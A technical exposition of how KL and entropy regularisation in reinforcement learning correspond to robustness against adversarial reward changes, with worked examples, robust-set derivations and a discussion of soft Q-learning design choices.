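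As in the earlier coin-flip example, some policies are safer than others despite the indifference. Against a policy that always plays action one, the adversary would lower that action's reward by log 2 ≈ 0.693, leaving 0.407. The uniform policy guarantees 0.95 because it incurs no penalty. Playing the two actions with probabilities 0.574 and 0.426 raises the guarantee by only 0.011, so most of the protection at β = 1 comes from staying close to the reference policy.

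### The rewards that the guarantee covers

A designer may prefer a plain list of the rewards for which the policy is safe. Brekelmans and colleagues showed that one can replace the price with a constraint on the adversary:

Σ π0(a) · exp(β·Δr(a)) ≤ 1

The robust set contains the rewards r − Δr for which the adversary's total payment, net of refunds, is at most zero, which means Σ π0(a)·exp(β·Δr(a)) ≤ 1. For any reward in the set, the penalty formula implies that Σ π(a)·Δr(a) is at most KL/β. The policy therefore earns at least its nominal reward minus its penalty, and the softmax policy earns at least V. At the adversary's best reply, exp(β·Δr(a)) equals π(a)/π0(a), so the sum is exactly 1 and the changed reward always lies on the boundary of the set. In the example, these ratios are 1.149 and 0.851 at β = 1, and 1.905 and 0.095 at β = 10, and each pair averages 1.

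For a single decision, the constraint depends only on π0 and β, not on the agent's policy. So the softmax policy is also the worst-case policy for a fixed uncertainty set in the sense of the previous section, although the designer did not choose this set directly.

In a plot with the reward of action one on the horizontal axis and that of action two on the vertical axis, the boundary at β = 1 is a smooth curve through the nominal point (1.1, 0.8). The set is the curve and everything above and to the right of it. The curve has two asymptotes, a vertical line at 0.407 and a horizontal line at 0.107. The worst point for the softmax policy is (0.961, 0.961), where the curve crosses the diagonal. The slope there is −0.574/0.426 ≈ −1.35, and its magnitude is the ratio of the action probabilities.

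A smaller β gives a larger set. At β = 0.1, the visible part of the boundary is almost a straight line with a slope of −1. At β = 10, the curve bends sharply near the nominal point and approaches lines at 1.031 and 0.731. As β grows further, the set shrinks towards the rewards that are at least as high as the nominal ones for every action, and the protection against reductions disappears.

The set is unusual in one respect that matters for its use. Because the exponential function is convex, the constraint implies

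Σ π0(a) · Δr(a) ≤ 0

The adversary can never lower the average reward under the reference policy, so if it lowers one reward, it must raise another. At β = 1, action one's reward can fall by 0.5 only if action two's reward rises by at least 1.046. The set therefore excludes the ordinary case where the designer has overrated action one by 0.5 and is right about action two. In that case the softmax policy earns 0.685, well below the value of 0.961.

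The guarantee can be extended to such errors at a discount. Lowering all rewards by the same constant lowers every policy's return by that constant, so for any error Δr at all, the softmax policy earns at least

V − (1/β) · log Σ π0(a) · exp(β·Δr(a))

For an error of 0.5 in action one alone, the discount is 0.281 and the guarantee is 0.680, just below the actual 0.685. This guarantee is more useful than the value V alone to a designer with a particular error in mind.

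The reference policy also shapes the set. The adversary can lower action a's reward by at most (1/β)·log(1/π0(a)), however much it raises the other rewards. With a reference of (⅔, ⅓), which Brekelmans and colleagues also plotted, and β = 1, the reward for action one can fall by less than 0.405 and the reward for action two by less than 1.099. The best policy then plays action one with probability 0.730 instead of 0.574. Giving an action a high reference probability is therefore like claiming to know its reward well. That claim may be reasonable if π0 comes from long experience with the action, but it has no evidence behind it if the designer picked π0 for convenience.

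### The limits of β

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, described how the value V changes over the full range of β. As β approaches zero, the penalty outweighs the reward, so the policy approaches π0 and V approaches the average reward under π0, which is 0.95 in the example. As β grows without limit, the penalty vanishes, the agent plays only the best actions, and V approaches the plain maximum of 1.1. V never exceeds the highest nominal reward, and for finite positive β it is a softened maximum.

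The formulas also make sense for negative β, but the penalty switches sign and the policy in the formula now minimises the objective. An opponent now chooses the action and is penalised for leaving π0, whereas with positive β the agent chooses the action and an opponent changes the reward. At β = −10, action one has a probability of 0.047 and V is 0.864. As β approaches minus infinity, V approaches the minimum reward of 0.8.

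Nobody would want an agent to act that way, but the approach is useful for quantities outside the agent's control. Ortega and colleagues applied it to the Ellsberg paradox, in which people bet on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two boxes, knowing the proportion of black balls in only one of them. Most people bet on the known box, and still do when the winning colour changes from black to white. No single belief about the unknown box can explain this, but a negative β for its composition can. Suppose the known box is half black, a win is worth 1, and all 101 possible compositions of the unknown box have equal reference probability. At β = −1, a bet on the unknown box is then worth about 0.458 for either colour, compared with 0.5 for the known box.

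### An earlier result about forecasting

An older, related result in statistics comes from Grünwald and Dawid (2004), *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*. A forecaster announces a probability distribution q and suffers a loss of −log q(x) when outcome x occurs, while an opponent picks the true distribution from a known set. The entropy of a distribution p, −Σ p(x)·log p(x), measures how unpredictable its outcomes are. Under suitable conditions on the set, the forecaster minimizes the worst-case expected loss by announcing the distribution in the set with the highest entropy.

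Suppose the forecaster knows only that the probability of rain is at least 0.7. The highest-entropy distribution that fits this gives rain a probability of 0.7, and announcing it keeps the expected loss at or below 0.611. Announcing 0.5 gives a loss of 0.693 whatever the true probability is, and announcing 0.9 gives an expected loss of 0.765 if the true probability is 0.7. If the forecaster knows nothing about the probability, the uniform distribution is best.

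Any reward change on the boundary of the robust set can be written as Δr(a) = (1/β)·log(q(a)/π0(a)) for some distribution q, because the constraint then only requires the probabilities q(a) to sum to 1. We can read q as the adversary's prediction of the agent's action. The adversary lowers the reward of actions to which q gives more probability than π0 does, and it does the most damage when q matches the agent's policy. An agent that randomizes its actions is harder to predict, so it loses less.

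*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) used the forecasting result to analyse agents that receive an entropy bonus, with no reference policy. Here the adversary replaces r(a) with r(a) − log q(a). For two actions with rewards of 2 and 1, the best policy plays the first action with probability 0.731 and has a value of 2.313. This value is higher than either reward because −log q(a) is never negative, so the adversary can only raise rewards.

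Brekelmans and colleagues objected that robustness to reward increases alone is of little use, and that without a reference policy, stronger regularisation seems to shrink the robust set. Using the KL divergence from a uniform policy instead of the entropy solves both problems. For two actions, this subtracts the constant (log 2)/β from the objective. In the example, the value becomes 1.620, the robust set includes the nominal rewards and some reductions, and a smaller β makes the set larger. The policy is the same in both versions, so the choice affects only which rewards the guarantee covers.

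### Other divergences

The KL divergence never rules out an action that π0 allows. Even at β = 10, the agent in the example plays the worse action 4.7% of the time. Brekelmans and colleagues extended the analysis to α-divergences, a family that contains the KL divergence as the case α = 1. For other values of α except 0, the divergence is

D(π) = ( 1 − Σ π0(a)^(1−α) · π(a)^α ) / ( α·(1−α) )

As before, the robust set contains the reward changes that lower no policy's expected reward by more than that policy's penalty, so Σ π(a)·Δr(a) ≤ D(π)/β for every π.

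The case α = 2 is easy to solve by hand. The penalty is then quadratic, and the probability of an action rises linearly with its reward until it reaches 0 or 1. For two actions and a uniform reference policy, the probability of action one is

½ · ( 1 + β · (r(1) − r(2))/2 )

cut off at 0 and 1. With rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, this gives 0.575 at β = 1, almost the same as the KL result. The agent stops playing action two altogether once β reaches 20/3, or about 6.7. Under the KL penalty this cannot happen, because the slope of the logarithm becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, and a first small amount of probability on any action is always worth adding. Under the quadratic penalty the slope stays finite.

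At β = 10 the choice of α makes a visible difference:

| Divergence | Probability of action one | Guaranteed value | Limit on the reduction for action one |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = −1 | 0.802 | 1.012 | none |
| α = 1 (KL) | 0.953 | 1.036 | 0.069, never quite reached |
| α = 2 | 1 | 1.050 | 0.05 |

The limit in the last column equals the penalty for always playing action one. For α = −1 that penalty is infinite, so the adversary may lower action one's reward by any amount if it raises action two's reward enough. This gives a wider set and a more cautious policy. For α = 2, part of the set's boundary is vertical. Once the adversary has raised action two's reward by 0.15, it can lower action one's reward by the full 0.05, and it gains nothing by raising action two's reward further.

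Brekelmans and colleagues worked through this case and found that the changed rewards are no longer equal. Their worst-case formula gives 1.05 for action one and 0.95 for action two. The agent strictly prefers action one and never plays action two, so the adversary has no need to make action two equally attractive. Indifference therefore holds for the actions the agent plays, but it can fail for the ones it has dropped. Although the policy is deterministic, its value stays below the nominal 1.1 because always playing action one still incurs a penalty of 0.05.

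A designer who wants some actions never to occur could use α = 2, but the rewards and β would determine which ones. Giving a known dangerous action zero probability in π0 is a safer way to exclude it, since the KL penalty then rules it out at any finite β.

### Which β matches the designer's doubt?

The analysis derives a robust set from a given β, but it does not show a designer how to choose β from the evidence they have. Ortega and colleagues assume that this one number can summarize all the limits on an agent's deliberation. In one of their algorithms, β determines how many candidate actions the agent must sample before it accepts one, so the right value depends on the computing budget. There is no reason that value should also describe how wrong the reward might be.

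The value of β has no meaning apart from the scale of the reward either. If a designer switches from pounds to pence, all rewards grow by a factor of 100, and β must be divided by 100 to keep the policy the same. An observer also cannot recover β by watching the agent. Ortega and colleagues showed how to convert a problem with one β into an equivalent problem with another, by scaling each reward's distance from V. An agent with β = 1 and rewards of 1.1 and 0.8 has the same policy and the same value as an agent with β = 10 and rewards of about 0.975 and 0.945.

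A β calibrated to match an uncertainty set that comes from evidence also depends on the nominal rewards, so it can stop matching the set when they change. In the previous section, a ball with radius 0.5 represented measurement noise, and its best policy played action one with probability 0.734. The KL penalty gives the same policy at β ≈ 3.4. Now suppose the nominal reward of action two is 0.5 instead of 0.8. The measurement noise is the same, so the radius is still 0.5. The gap between the rewards is now 0.6, which is more than the radius, so the worst-case policy for the ball always plays action one. At β = 3.4 the softmax policy still plays action two with probability about 0.12, and no finite β would bring that to zero.

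## From one decision to many: what entropy regularisation guarantees

A designer can apply the same penalty in every state of a longer problem. The agent then maximises

Σ μ(s,a) · r(s,a) − (1/β) · Σ μ(s) · KL(s)

where μ(s) is the discounted frequency of visits to state s, and KL(s) is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy in that state. With a uniform reference policy, this is closely related to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for choosing actions unpredictably. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm for simulated robots, works this way. The adversary from the single decision reappears in this longer problem, but the agent's choices now also determine which states it reaches, and this affects what the guarantee covers.

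### Any concave objective is a game

The return is generally not a concave function of the policy, because a change in one state alters how often the agent visits the others. As a function of the occupancy measure, however, the nominal return is linear and the KL penalty is convex, so the whole objective is concave. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved that concavity is enough to produce an adversary. Let F(μ) be any concave objective that meets a mild continuity condition, and let J\*(r′) be the best return that any policy can earn under a reward function r′. Their Theorem 1 is

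max over μ of F(μ) = min over r′ of [ J\*(r′) + C(r′) ]

with the price

C(r′) = max over μ of [ F(μ) − Σ μ(s,a) · r′(s,a) ]

The adversary picks r′ to make even the best policy's return low, and incurs a penalty C(r′). On the left-hand side of the theorem, μ must be an occupancy measure that some policy produces, but the maximum in C(r′) also includes weights on state-action pairs that no policy could produce. If F is the nominal return, C(r′) is infinite for any r′ other than r, so the adversary has to leave the reward unchanged.

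The proof starts from the definition of C, which implies F(μ) ≤ Σ μ·r′ + C(r′) for every r′. For each r′, the right-hand side is a linear function of μ plus a constant. Because F is concave, F(μ) equals the minimum of these functions over r′. The sum Σ μ·r′ + C(r′) is linear in μ and convex in r′, and the possible occupancy measures form a closed, bounded and convex set, so a minimax theorem by Ky Fan lets us swap the maximum over μ and the minimum over r′. The adversary then moves first and the agent's best reply earns J\*(r′), which gives the theorem.

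Theorem 2 adds that the occupancy measure μ\* that maximises F is also optimal for the adversary's reward r\*. This follows from a chain of inequalities:

F(μ\*) = J\*(r\*) + C(r\*) ≥ Σ μ\*·r\* + C(r\*) ≥ F(μ\*)

The equality follows from Theorem 1, the next step holds because no policy earns more than J\*(r\*), and the last step follows from the definition of C. The first and last expressions are equal, so μ\* earns exactly J\*(r\*).

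The theorems also cover objectives without a nominal reward. In imitation learning, for example, the agent tries to match an expert's visit frequencies μ_E. If F is minus the KL divergence from μ_E, with all frequencies scaled to sum to 1, the adversary's penalty is Σ μ_E(s,a)·exp(−r′(s,a)) − 1. Lowering rewards hurts the agent, but the penalty is high if rewards are low where the expert goes. Husain and colleagues obtained a similar formula for agents that only explore, with uniform frequencies in place of the expert's. Since the designer specifies no reward in these problems, there is no reward error to protect against, and the adversary is only a way to rewrite the objective.

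When there is a nominal reward and a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, the price for lowering the reward by Δr is

(1/β) · max over s of [ Σ π0(a|s) · exp(β·Δr(s,a)) − 1 ]

again with frequencies scaled to sum to 1. The sum runs over the actions in one state, and only the state with the largest sum counts. An adversary that has paid for a change in one state can therefore make equally expensive changes in all the others for free.

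### The adversary's reward has a simple form

The best return J\*(r′) is itself the solution of a minimisation. It is the lowest average of V(s) over the starting states among all functions V that satisfy

V(s) ≥ r′(s,a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

for every state and action. Theorem 3 inserts this into the game, so that the adversary chooses both V and r′. For a given V, the constraint allows each reward to be at most

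r_V(s,a) = V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)]

If raising a reward never increases the adversary's penalty, the adversary does no worse by raising every reward to this limit. Husain and colleagues concluded that r_V, with the best V, is then an optimal choice for the adversary. The KL penalty meets this condition.

Under r_V every policy has the same return. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁ and s₂ collects V(s₀) − γV(s₁), then γV(s₁) − γ²V(s₂), and so on. The later terms cancel on average, leaving V(s₀). This weakens Theorem 2, which Husain and colleagues described as particularly striking. The regularised policy is optimal for the adversary's reward, but so is every other policy. The regularised policy differs from the others in its guarantee against the adversary's other options, as with the coin flip in the single decision.

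### The worst-case change is the advantage

Brekelmans and colleagues connected this reward to the policy. Let V(s) now be the best value of the regularised objective from state s, and let Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[V(s′)]. Under the KL penalty, the best policy is a softmax in each state:

π\*(a|s) = π0(a|s) · exp( β · (Q(s,a) − V(s)) )

The adversary's best reply has the same form as in a single decision, (1/β)·log(π\*(a|s)/π0(a|s)). With many decisions, this equals Q(s,a) − V(s), the action's advantage, which is how much the action's value exceeds the state's. Subtracting the advantage from r(s,a) gives V(s) − γ·E[V(s′)], the formula of Husain and colleagues.

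Murphy's three-square corridor, with the agent again starting at the top, shows what this adversary does. With γ = 0.9, β = 5 and a uniform reference policy, the values of the three squares are 0.494, 0.693 and 0.890 from top to bottom, and the game has this solution:

| Square and move | Nominal reward | Probability | Worst-case reduction | Changed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top, down | 0 | 0.958 | 0.130 | −0.130 |
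| Top, up | 0 | 0.042 | −0.494 | 0.494 |
| Middle, down | 0 | 0.856 | 0.107 | −0.107 |
| Middle, up | 0 | 0.144 | −0.249 | 0.249 |
| Bottom, down | 1 | 0.868 | 0.110 | 0.890 |
| Bottom, up | 0 | 0.132 | −0.266 | 0.266 |

An agent that leaves immediately through the upper exit collects 0.494 under the changed rewards. An agent that always moves down collects −0.130 − 0.9 × 0.107 + 0.81 × 0.890, which is also 0.494 up to rounding. The adversary changes the rewards of all six moves, although a designer might be certain that five of them have a reward of 0 and be unsure only about the exit's reward. The advantage depends on what an action leads to later, so it does not reflect how well the designer knows the immediate reward.

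Brekelmans and colleagues drew the same kind of picture for a grid world, where an agent gains 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. They trained the agent by tabular Q-learning at γ = 0.99 with three strengths of regularisation. In the square to the left of the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right and raises the rewards for moving up or down towards the water. Under the weakest regularisation, the agent's policy is nearly deterministic and the adversary's changes are small. They checked that each policy was optimal by confirming that Q minus the worst-case change was equal across the actions in every square.

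When the penalty allows the policy to drop an action, Q − V is the worst-case change only for the actions the policy still plays. In the earlier example with α = 2 and β = 10, subtracting Q − V would leave a reward of 1.05 for the dropped action instead of 0.95. The adversary does equally well either way, because the agent never collects that reward.

### The theorem for entropy bonuses

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, analysed the entropy bonus directly, with no reference policy. They considered runs of T steps and β = 1, so the agent maximises its expected reward plus the entropy of its action choice at every step. Their Theorem 4.1 concerns any policy that gives every action a positive probability. It equates the maximum-entropy objective with the policy's lowest return over the reward changes that satisfy

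E[ Σₜ log Σₐ exp(Δr(sₜ,a)) ] ≤ ε

The expectation is over the states the policy visits, and ε is a budget for the whole run. The adversary can use it to make large changes in a few states or small changes in many.

The lowest return equals the maximum-entropy objective only when ε = 0, not for some positive ε as the theorem states. In each state, the expected loss Σ π(a|s)·Δr(s,a) is at most log Σ exp(Δr(s,a)) minus the policy's entropy there. Summing this bound over the run shows that the lowest return is the maximum-entropy objective minus ε. The proof drops this constant when it replaces the constraint with a penalty. Eysenbach and Levine also use ε = 0 in their appendix when they study the strength of the entropy bonus.

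A positive budget is still useful if the designer subtracts it from the guarantee. In one of the paper's examples, the reward contains a penalty (a − a\*)² for departing from a desired action a\*. The adversary halves the weight of this penalty and moves the desired action by a distance d, which requires a budget of d² plus a constant per step.

### Is the policy robust for its own training reward?

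Eysenbach and Levine wrote that maximum-entropy training is not robust with respect to the reward function it uses. They made this remark while discussing changed transitions, for which their theory requires a more pessimistic training reward. The set for changed rewards has the same peculiarity. For a general β and ε = 0, a sufficient condition for belonging to it is

Σₐ exp(β·Δr(s,a)) ≤ 1 in every state

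If the reward is unchanged, Δr = 0 and the sum equals the number of actions. With two or more actions, the sum exceeds 1, so the set does not contain the training reward. Every term must also be below 1, so the condition covers only reward increases, as in the single-decision case.

In the corridor, the policy in the table earns 0.723 under the nominal reward. The entropy bonus adds about 0.424 to its KL-regularised value of 0.494, which gives a maximum-entropy objective of 0.918. No policy can earn more than 0.81 under the nominal reward, so 0.918 cannot be a guarantee for that reward.

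Surprisingly, stronger regularisation makes this set smaller. If the adversary raises both rewards equally in a state with two actions, each must rise by at least (log 2)/β to satisfy the condition. This minimum is 0.07 at β = 10 but 6.9 at β = 0.1, where regularisation is stronger. Eysenbach and Levine concluded that stronger regularisation makes the policy robust to fewer rewards. They added that robustness to more rewards is not always desirable, because an agent that guards against everything may do nothing.

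The reply of Brekelmans and colleagues, to use the KL divergence from a uniform policy instead, carries over from the single decision. For k actions, it lowers the objective by (log k)/β per step, and the condition becomes

Σₐ exp(β·Δr(s,a)) ≤ k

Unchanged rewards now satisfy it exactly. In Eysenbach and Levine's theorem at β = 1, the reply amounts to setting ε to log k per step and lowering the guarantee by the same amount. Both versions of the inequality hold for the same policy.

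The offset can become large over many decisions. In a problem that never ends, with four actions, β = 1 and γ = 0.99, it adds up to 100 × log 4, or about 139. In a grid world where the pill is worth 5, almost all of a maximum-entropy objective could come from this constant, and a designer who read the objective as a guaranteed return would be badly misled.

The KL version also removes a dependence on units when actions are continuous and an integral over the action range replaces the sum over actions. For a steering command between −1 and 1, the integral at Δr = 0 is 2, so the entropy version excludes the training reward. In units four times as large, the range is 0.5 wide, so the integral is 0.5 and the entropy version includes the training reward. In the KL version with a uniform reference density, the integral at Δr = 0 is 1 in any units.

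However, both versions lead to the same best policy only if the offset (log k)/β adds up to the same total for every policy. This fails if the agent can end the run early or if states differ in their number of actions. Suppose that at each step the agent can stop, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, or wait, which gives a reward of 0 and changes nothing. At γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the best policy stops with probability 0.54 at each step under the KL penalty, but only 0.22 under the entropy bonus, because every further step adds another bonus. The two policies agree again if the agent keeps receiving a bonus of log 2 per step after it stops. The reply therefore settles which rewards a given policy is safe for, but in problems that can end early, the choice of formula also changes the behaviour.

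### A set that moves with the policy

For a single decision, the robust set depends only on π0 and β. In a sequence, it may also depend on how often the policy visits each state. For any reward change Δr, a KL-regularised policy earns at least its regularised objective minus

Σ μ(s) · (1/β) · log Σₐ π0(a|s) · exp(β·Δr(s,a))

The guarantee holds in full whenever this sum is at most zero. Eysenbach and Levine's theorem also averages over states, and both averages weight each state by how often it is visited by the policy that the guarantee covers.

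One possible reward function for the corridor adds 0.1 to both moves in the top square and subtracts 0.3 from both moves in the bottom square. A policy that moves up or down at random visits these squares with discounted frequencies of 1.34 and 0.34. Its gain of 0.134 exceeds its loss of 0.102, so the reward function is in the random policy's robust set. The policy trained at β = 5 has frequencies of 1.14 and 0.83. Its loss of 0.250 exceeds its gain of 0.114, so the same reward function is outside that policy's robust set.

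The uncertainty set changes with the policy, so this is not a max-min problem over a fixed set. A designer cannot determine which policy is safest for a particular list of possible rewards by comparing policies across these sets.

Requiring Σₐ π0(a|s)·exp(β·Δr(s,a)) ≤ 1 separately in every state, as Brekelmans and colleagues do for the KL penalty, recovers a fixed set. This set is smaller, but each policy has the same worst-case return over it, because the worst-case change satisfies the condition with equality in every state. The KL-regularised policy is therefore an exact solution of a max-min problem over a fixed rectangular set. The set still comes from π0 and β, not from evidence about the reward. It also lets the adversary choose the worst reward change in every state at once, which is a strong assumption if reward errors in different states have a common cause.

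The same penalty can also correspond to more than one uncertainty set. Brekelmans and colleagues compared their set with one from Derman and colleagues, who start from an uncertainty set and derive the penalty. In the second set, each reward may fall by at most (1/β)·log(π(a|s)/π0(a|s)), which depends on the policy. For the single decision with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8 and β = 1, this set contains every pair in which both rewards are at least 0.961. It excludes the nominal reward, because action two's reward is only 0.8. The worst case is the same as before, but the designer would get a very different answer about which rewards are safe.

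Penalties on the occupancy measure itself lead to yet another shape. If the agent pays for the KL divergence of its visit frequencies from reference frequencies μ0, the condition is a single sum over all state-action pairs:

Σ μ0(s,a) · exp(β·Δr(s,a)) ≤ 1

with μ0 scaled to sum to 1. The set is then coupled, since a large reduction in one state uses up room for reductions elsewhere. Brekelmans and colleagues found that the step from a price to a fixed condition fails for most other α-divergences of the occupancy measure, because the price of the worst-case change then varies with the policy.

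### Stronger regularisation lowers the guarantee

A larger penalty enlarges the robust set and gives the adversary more options, so the guaranteed return can only fall. Brekelmans and colleagues found this in their grid world, where the policy with the strongest penalty faced the strongest adversary and had the lowest regularised value. In the corridor, the effect can be calculated exactly. The last column shows each policy's return if the lower exit actually gives a reward of 0.5 instead of 1 and the designer is right about everything else.

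| β | Nominal return | Guaranteed return | Return if the exit pays 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.305 | 0.234 | 0.152 |
| 5 | 0.723 | 0.494 | 0.362 |
| 20 | 0.807 | 0.717 | 0.404 |
| No penalty | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.405 |

The guaranteed return never drops below the nominal return of the reference policy, because that policy incurs no penalty. Here the reference policy moves at random, and its nominal return is 0.170.

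In the last column, every policy earns less than its guarantee because the robust sets do not cover an overvalued exit, just as they did not cover an overrated action in the single decision. Policies with stronger penalties do worse under this error because they spend more time on moves that earn no reward, and the error does not raise the reward of those moves. A penalty helps against a reward error only if the moves it makes more frequent are worth more, relative to the others, than the designer believed. This happens under the adversary's reward, but a designer who merely overrated the goal should not expect it.

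### Can maximum-entropy training solve every robust problem?

Eysenbach and Levine also proved a lemma in the opposite direction. Take any collection of reward functions and consider the policy with the highest worst-case return over it, a problem that Eysenbach and Levine had defined for whole runs in their 2019 paper. Then there is a single reward function for which maximum-entropy training yields such a policy. The proof takes a solution π\* of the robust problem and sets

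r(s,a) = log π\*(a|s)

At β = 1, the maximum-entropy objective is then the expected sum of log π\*(a|s) − log π(a|s), which is minus the KL divergence of π from π\* in the visited states. Its maximum is zero, which the agent reaches by copying π\*.

The construction takes the robust policy π\* as an input, so it can't be used to find one. It would work just as well for a policy with a terrible worst-case return, because the proof never uses the robustness of π\*. It also needs infinitely negative rewards when π\* excludes an action. In the earlier example with three actions and two candidates, the robust policy chooses actions one and two with equal probability and never chooses action three, so the training reward for action three would have to be log 0. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that learning this reward still requires doing the robust optimisation.

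They therefore proposed an approximation that does not need the solution. It looks for a training reward r̂ that satisfies

Σₐ exp( r̂(s,a) − r′(s,a) ) ≤ 1

for every state and every candidate r′. All the candidates then lie in the robust set of r̂, so the maximum-entropy objective for r̂ is a lower bound on the policy's worst-case return. The method alternates between improving r̂ and improving the policy in order to raise this bound. For a single decision there is a shortcut. Once we insert the softmax policy, the problem becomes a linear program in the values exp(r̂(a)).

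In the three-action example, this program's solution at β = 1 is to always play action three, which guarantees 0.4. The coin flip would earn 0.5, but the method can certify only 0.380 for it. Multiplying all the candidate rewards by ½, which is the same as setting β = 0.5, raises the coin flip's certified value to 0.438 in the original units, and the method then chooses it. The switch occurs at β ≈ 0.82. A designer using this method would therefore have to try several values of β, even though β does not appear in the original robust problem.

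Eysenbach and Levine tested the method on ten random single-decision problems, each with five actions and five candidate reward functions. They scaled the results so that the best possible worst-case reward was 1. The method averaged 0.91, compared with 0.60 for choosing at random and 0.56 for ranking actions by their lowest reward. These results show that the bound can be tight enough to be useful for a single decision.

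Longer problems make the method more cautious, because the condition on r̂ applies separately in each state. The robust set therefore also contains rewards that follow one candidate in some states and another elsewhere. If two experts disagree about the goal, the method protects against a combination of their views that neither holds.

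## Soft Q-learning and the squared Bellman error as robust methods

The formulas for the KL-regularised policy need the transition probabilities, which most agents do not know. Soft Q-learning learns the same policy from experience by changing the Q-learning target and how the agent picks actions. Husain and colleagues proposed a second link between Q-learning and robustness, through the squared error used to train the network. This link is weaker because ordinary deep Q-learning omits a term that the link depends on.

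### The soft Q-learning algorithm

The designer chooses π0 and β before training. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. In state s, choose action a with probability proportional to π0(a|s) · exp(β·Q(s,a;θ)), and store the transition (s, a, r, s′) in the replay memory.
2. Draw a random batch of transitions from the memory.
3. For each transition, compute the target y = r + γ · (1/β) · log Σ π0(a′|s′) · exp(β·Q(s′,a′;θ⁻)), or y = r if the run has ended.
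4. Adjust θ to reduce the squared error (y − Q(s,a;θ))².
5. At fixed intervals, copy θ into the target network's parameters θ⁻.

Suppose γ = 0.9, β = 1 and π0 is uniform. A transition has zero reward, and the target network gives the two next actions values of 1.1 and 0.8. Their soft maximum is 0.961, as in the single decision where these values were the rewards, so the target is 0.9 × 0.961 ≈ 0.865. Ordinary Q-learning would use 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99.

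| Rule for the next state's value | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximum | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Soft maximum with uniform π0 | 0.865 | 0.932 |
| Soft maximum without π0 | 1.489 | 0.994 |

The last row uses a plain sum of exponentials, which corresponds to an entropy bonus, so its targets do not guarantee any amount of reward.

Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, introduced a tabular version with a reference policy and proved that it converges for a fixed β under the usual conditions for Q-learning. If two Q-functions differ by at most ε everywhere, their soft maxima also differ by at most ε, so each backup multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

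Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, extended the method to neural networks and continuous actions, using the entropy version. Their agent stored a million transitions, trained on batches of 64, and in most tasks updated the target network every 1,000 steps. Continuous actions turn the sum into an integral, which they estimated from 50 sampled actions. They trained a second network to draw actions from the softmax policy. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, used the KL penalty with a reference policy, as in the steps above. On Atari, their soft versions did as well as or slightly better than the standard ones.

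These papers aimed at less noisy learning, better exploration and a clearer theory, and none of them tested their methods with a wrong reward function. Husain and colleagues did, training soft actor-critic on altered rewards and measuring its performance on the true ones. They added about 5 to every reward of −5 or less in a pendulum task, and about 3 to every reward of 0 or less for a simulated running robot. In both tasks, some regularisation worked better than none, but the strongest settings (β = 1 for the pendulum and β = 0.4 for the robot) did worse than milder ones.

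The robustness theorem does not predict this benefit. In the experiment, the true reward was sometimes lower than the training reward and never higher, whereas the robust set allows one action's reward to fall only if another's rises. The benefit may come from better exploration or from something particular to these two tasks.

### Which choices keep the guarantee

After exact convergence, the soft maximum of the Q-values in the starting state is the policy's worst-case return over the fixed set of reward changes that satisfy Σ π0(a|s) · exp(β·Δr(s,a)) ≤ 1 in every state. The replay memory, the target network and the exploration policy influence how fast the agent finds these Q-values, but the solution depends only on the environment, π0 and β.

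Some implementations use targets that sum the rewards of several steps before bootstrapping from the Q-function. Schulman and colleagues' formula for these targets subtracts the KL penalty at every step after the first. Summing the raw rewards instead would overstate the guarantee.

A designer may train with the softmax policy but deploy a greedy agent, which takes the action with the highest Q-value. In the single decision at β = 1, this lowers the guarantee from 0.961 to 0.407. In the three-square corridor at β = 5, it lowers the guarantee from 0.494 to 0.434, because the greedy agent always moves down and the adversary can take almost (log 2)/5 ≈ 0.139 from each of the agent's three moves. However, the greedy agent earns more than the softmax agent if the only error is an overvalued exit. A designer who mainly fears having overrated the goal may therefore be right to act greedily, even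 though the guarantee no longer holds.

*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) gives another reason to use the most probable action. It studies agents that receive an entropy bonus and a penalty for entering failure states. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the policy's most probable action is the same as in a problem that forbids failure. This helps against noise in the agent's actions but doesn't guarantee robustness to uncertain rewards.

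**Changing β.** Fox and colleagues raised β in proportion to the number of updates, so that the agent would rely more on its Q-values as they became more accurate. The method then turns into ordinary Q-learning and loses its protection against reward reductions. Haarnoja and colleagues wanted a nearly deterministic policy when they adapted a trained robot to a new task, so they reduced the entropy weight 1/β to 0.001 within 20 epochs. With two actions, a uniform π0 and the KL version, the adversary could then lower a reward by less than 0.0007.

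Changing β on a schedule does no harm if the schedule stops at a finite value and training continues until the Q-values settle, and the guarantee then applies to the final β. Rescaling the rewards during training also effectively changes β.

**Learning π0.** Brekelmans and colleagues mention algorithms that adapt the reference policy π0 during training. If the designer replaces π0 with the current policy after each round, ten rounds from a uniform start raise the probability of action one to 0.953 in the single decision at β = 1. The soft maximum in the last round is 1.084, but the policy guarantees only 0.583 over the original set.

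If π0 eventually equals the policy, the guarantee is empty because the set then contains only reward changes that do not lower this policy's return. The penalty is also zero, so the guarantee appears to equal the full nominal return. The designer can avoid this problem by learning the reference policy from earlier data and then freezing it.

Fox and colleagues designed the soft update to reduce the overestimation that noisy Q-values cause in Q-learning. Averaging the next Q-values under π0 gives a target that is too low, and taking their maximum gives one that is too high on average, so an intermediate β removes the bias. With that β the target is unbiased, so it includes no margin for errors in the reward.

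Suppose the estimates of the rewards 1.1 and 0.8 have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The ordinary maximum averages 1.257. The soft maximum at β = 1 averages 1.019, somewhat above the correct 0.961. At β = 10 it averages about 1.20 instead of 1.036, so the supposed guarantee exceeds the best nominal reward of 1.1.

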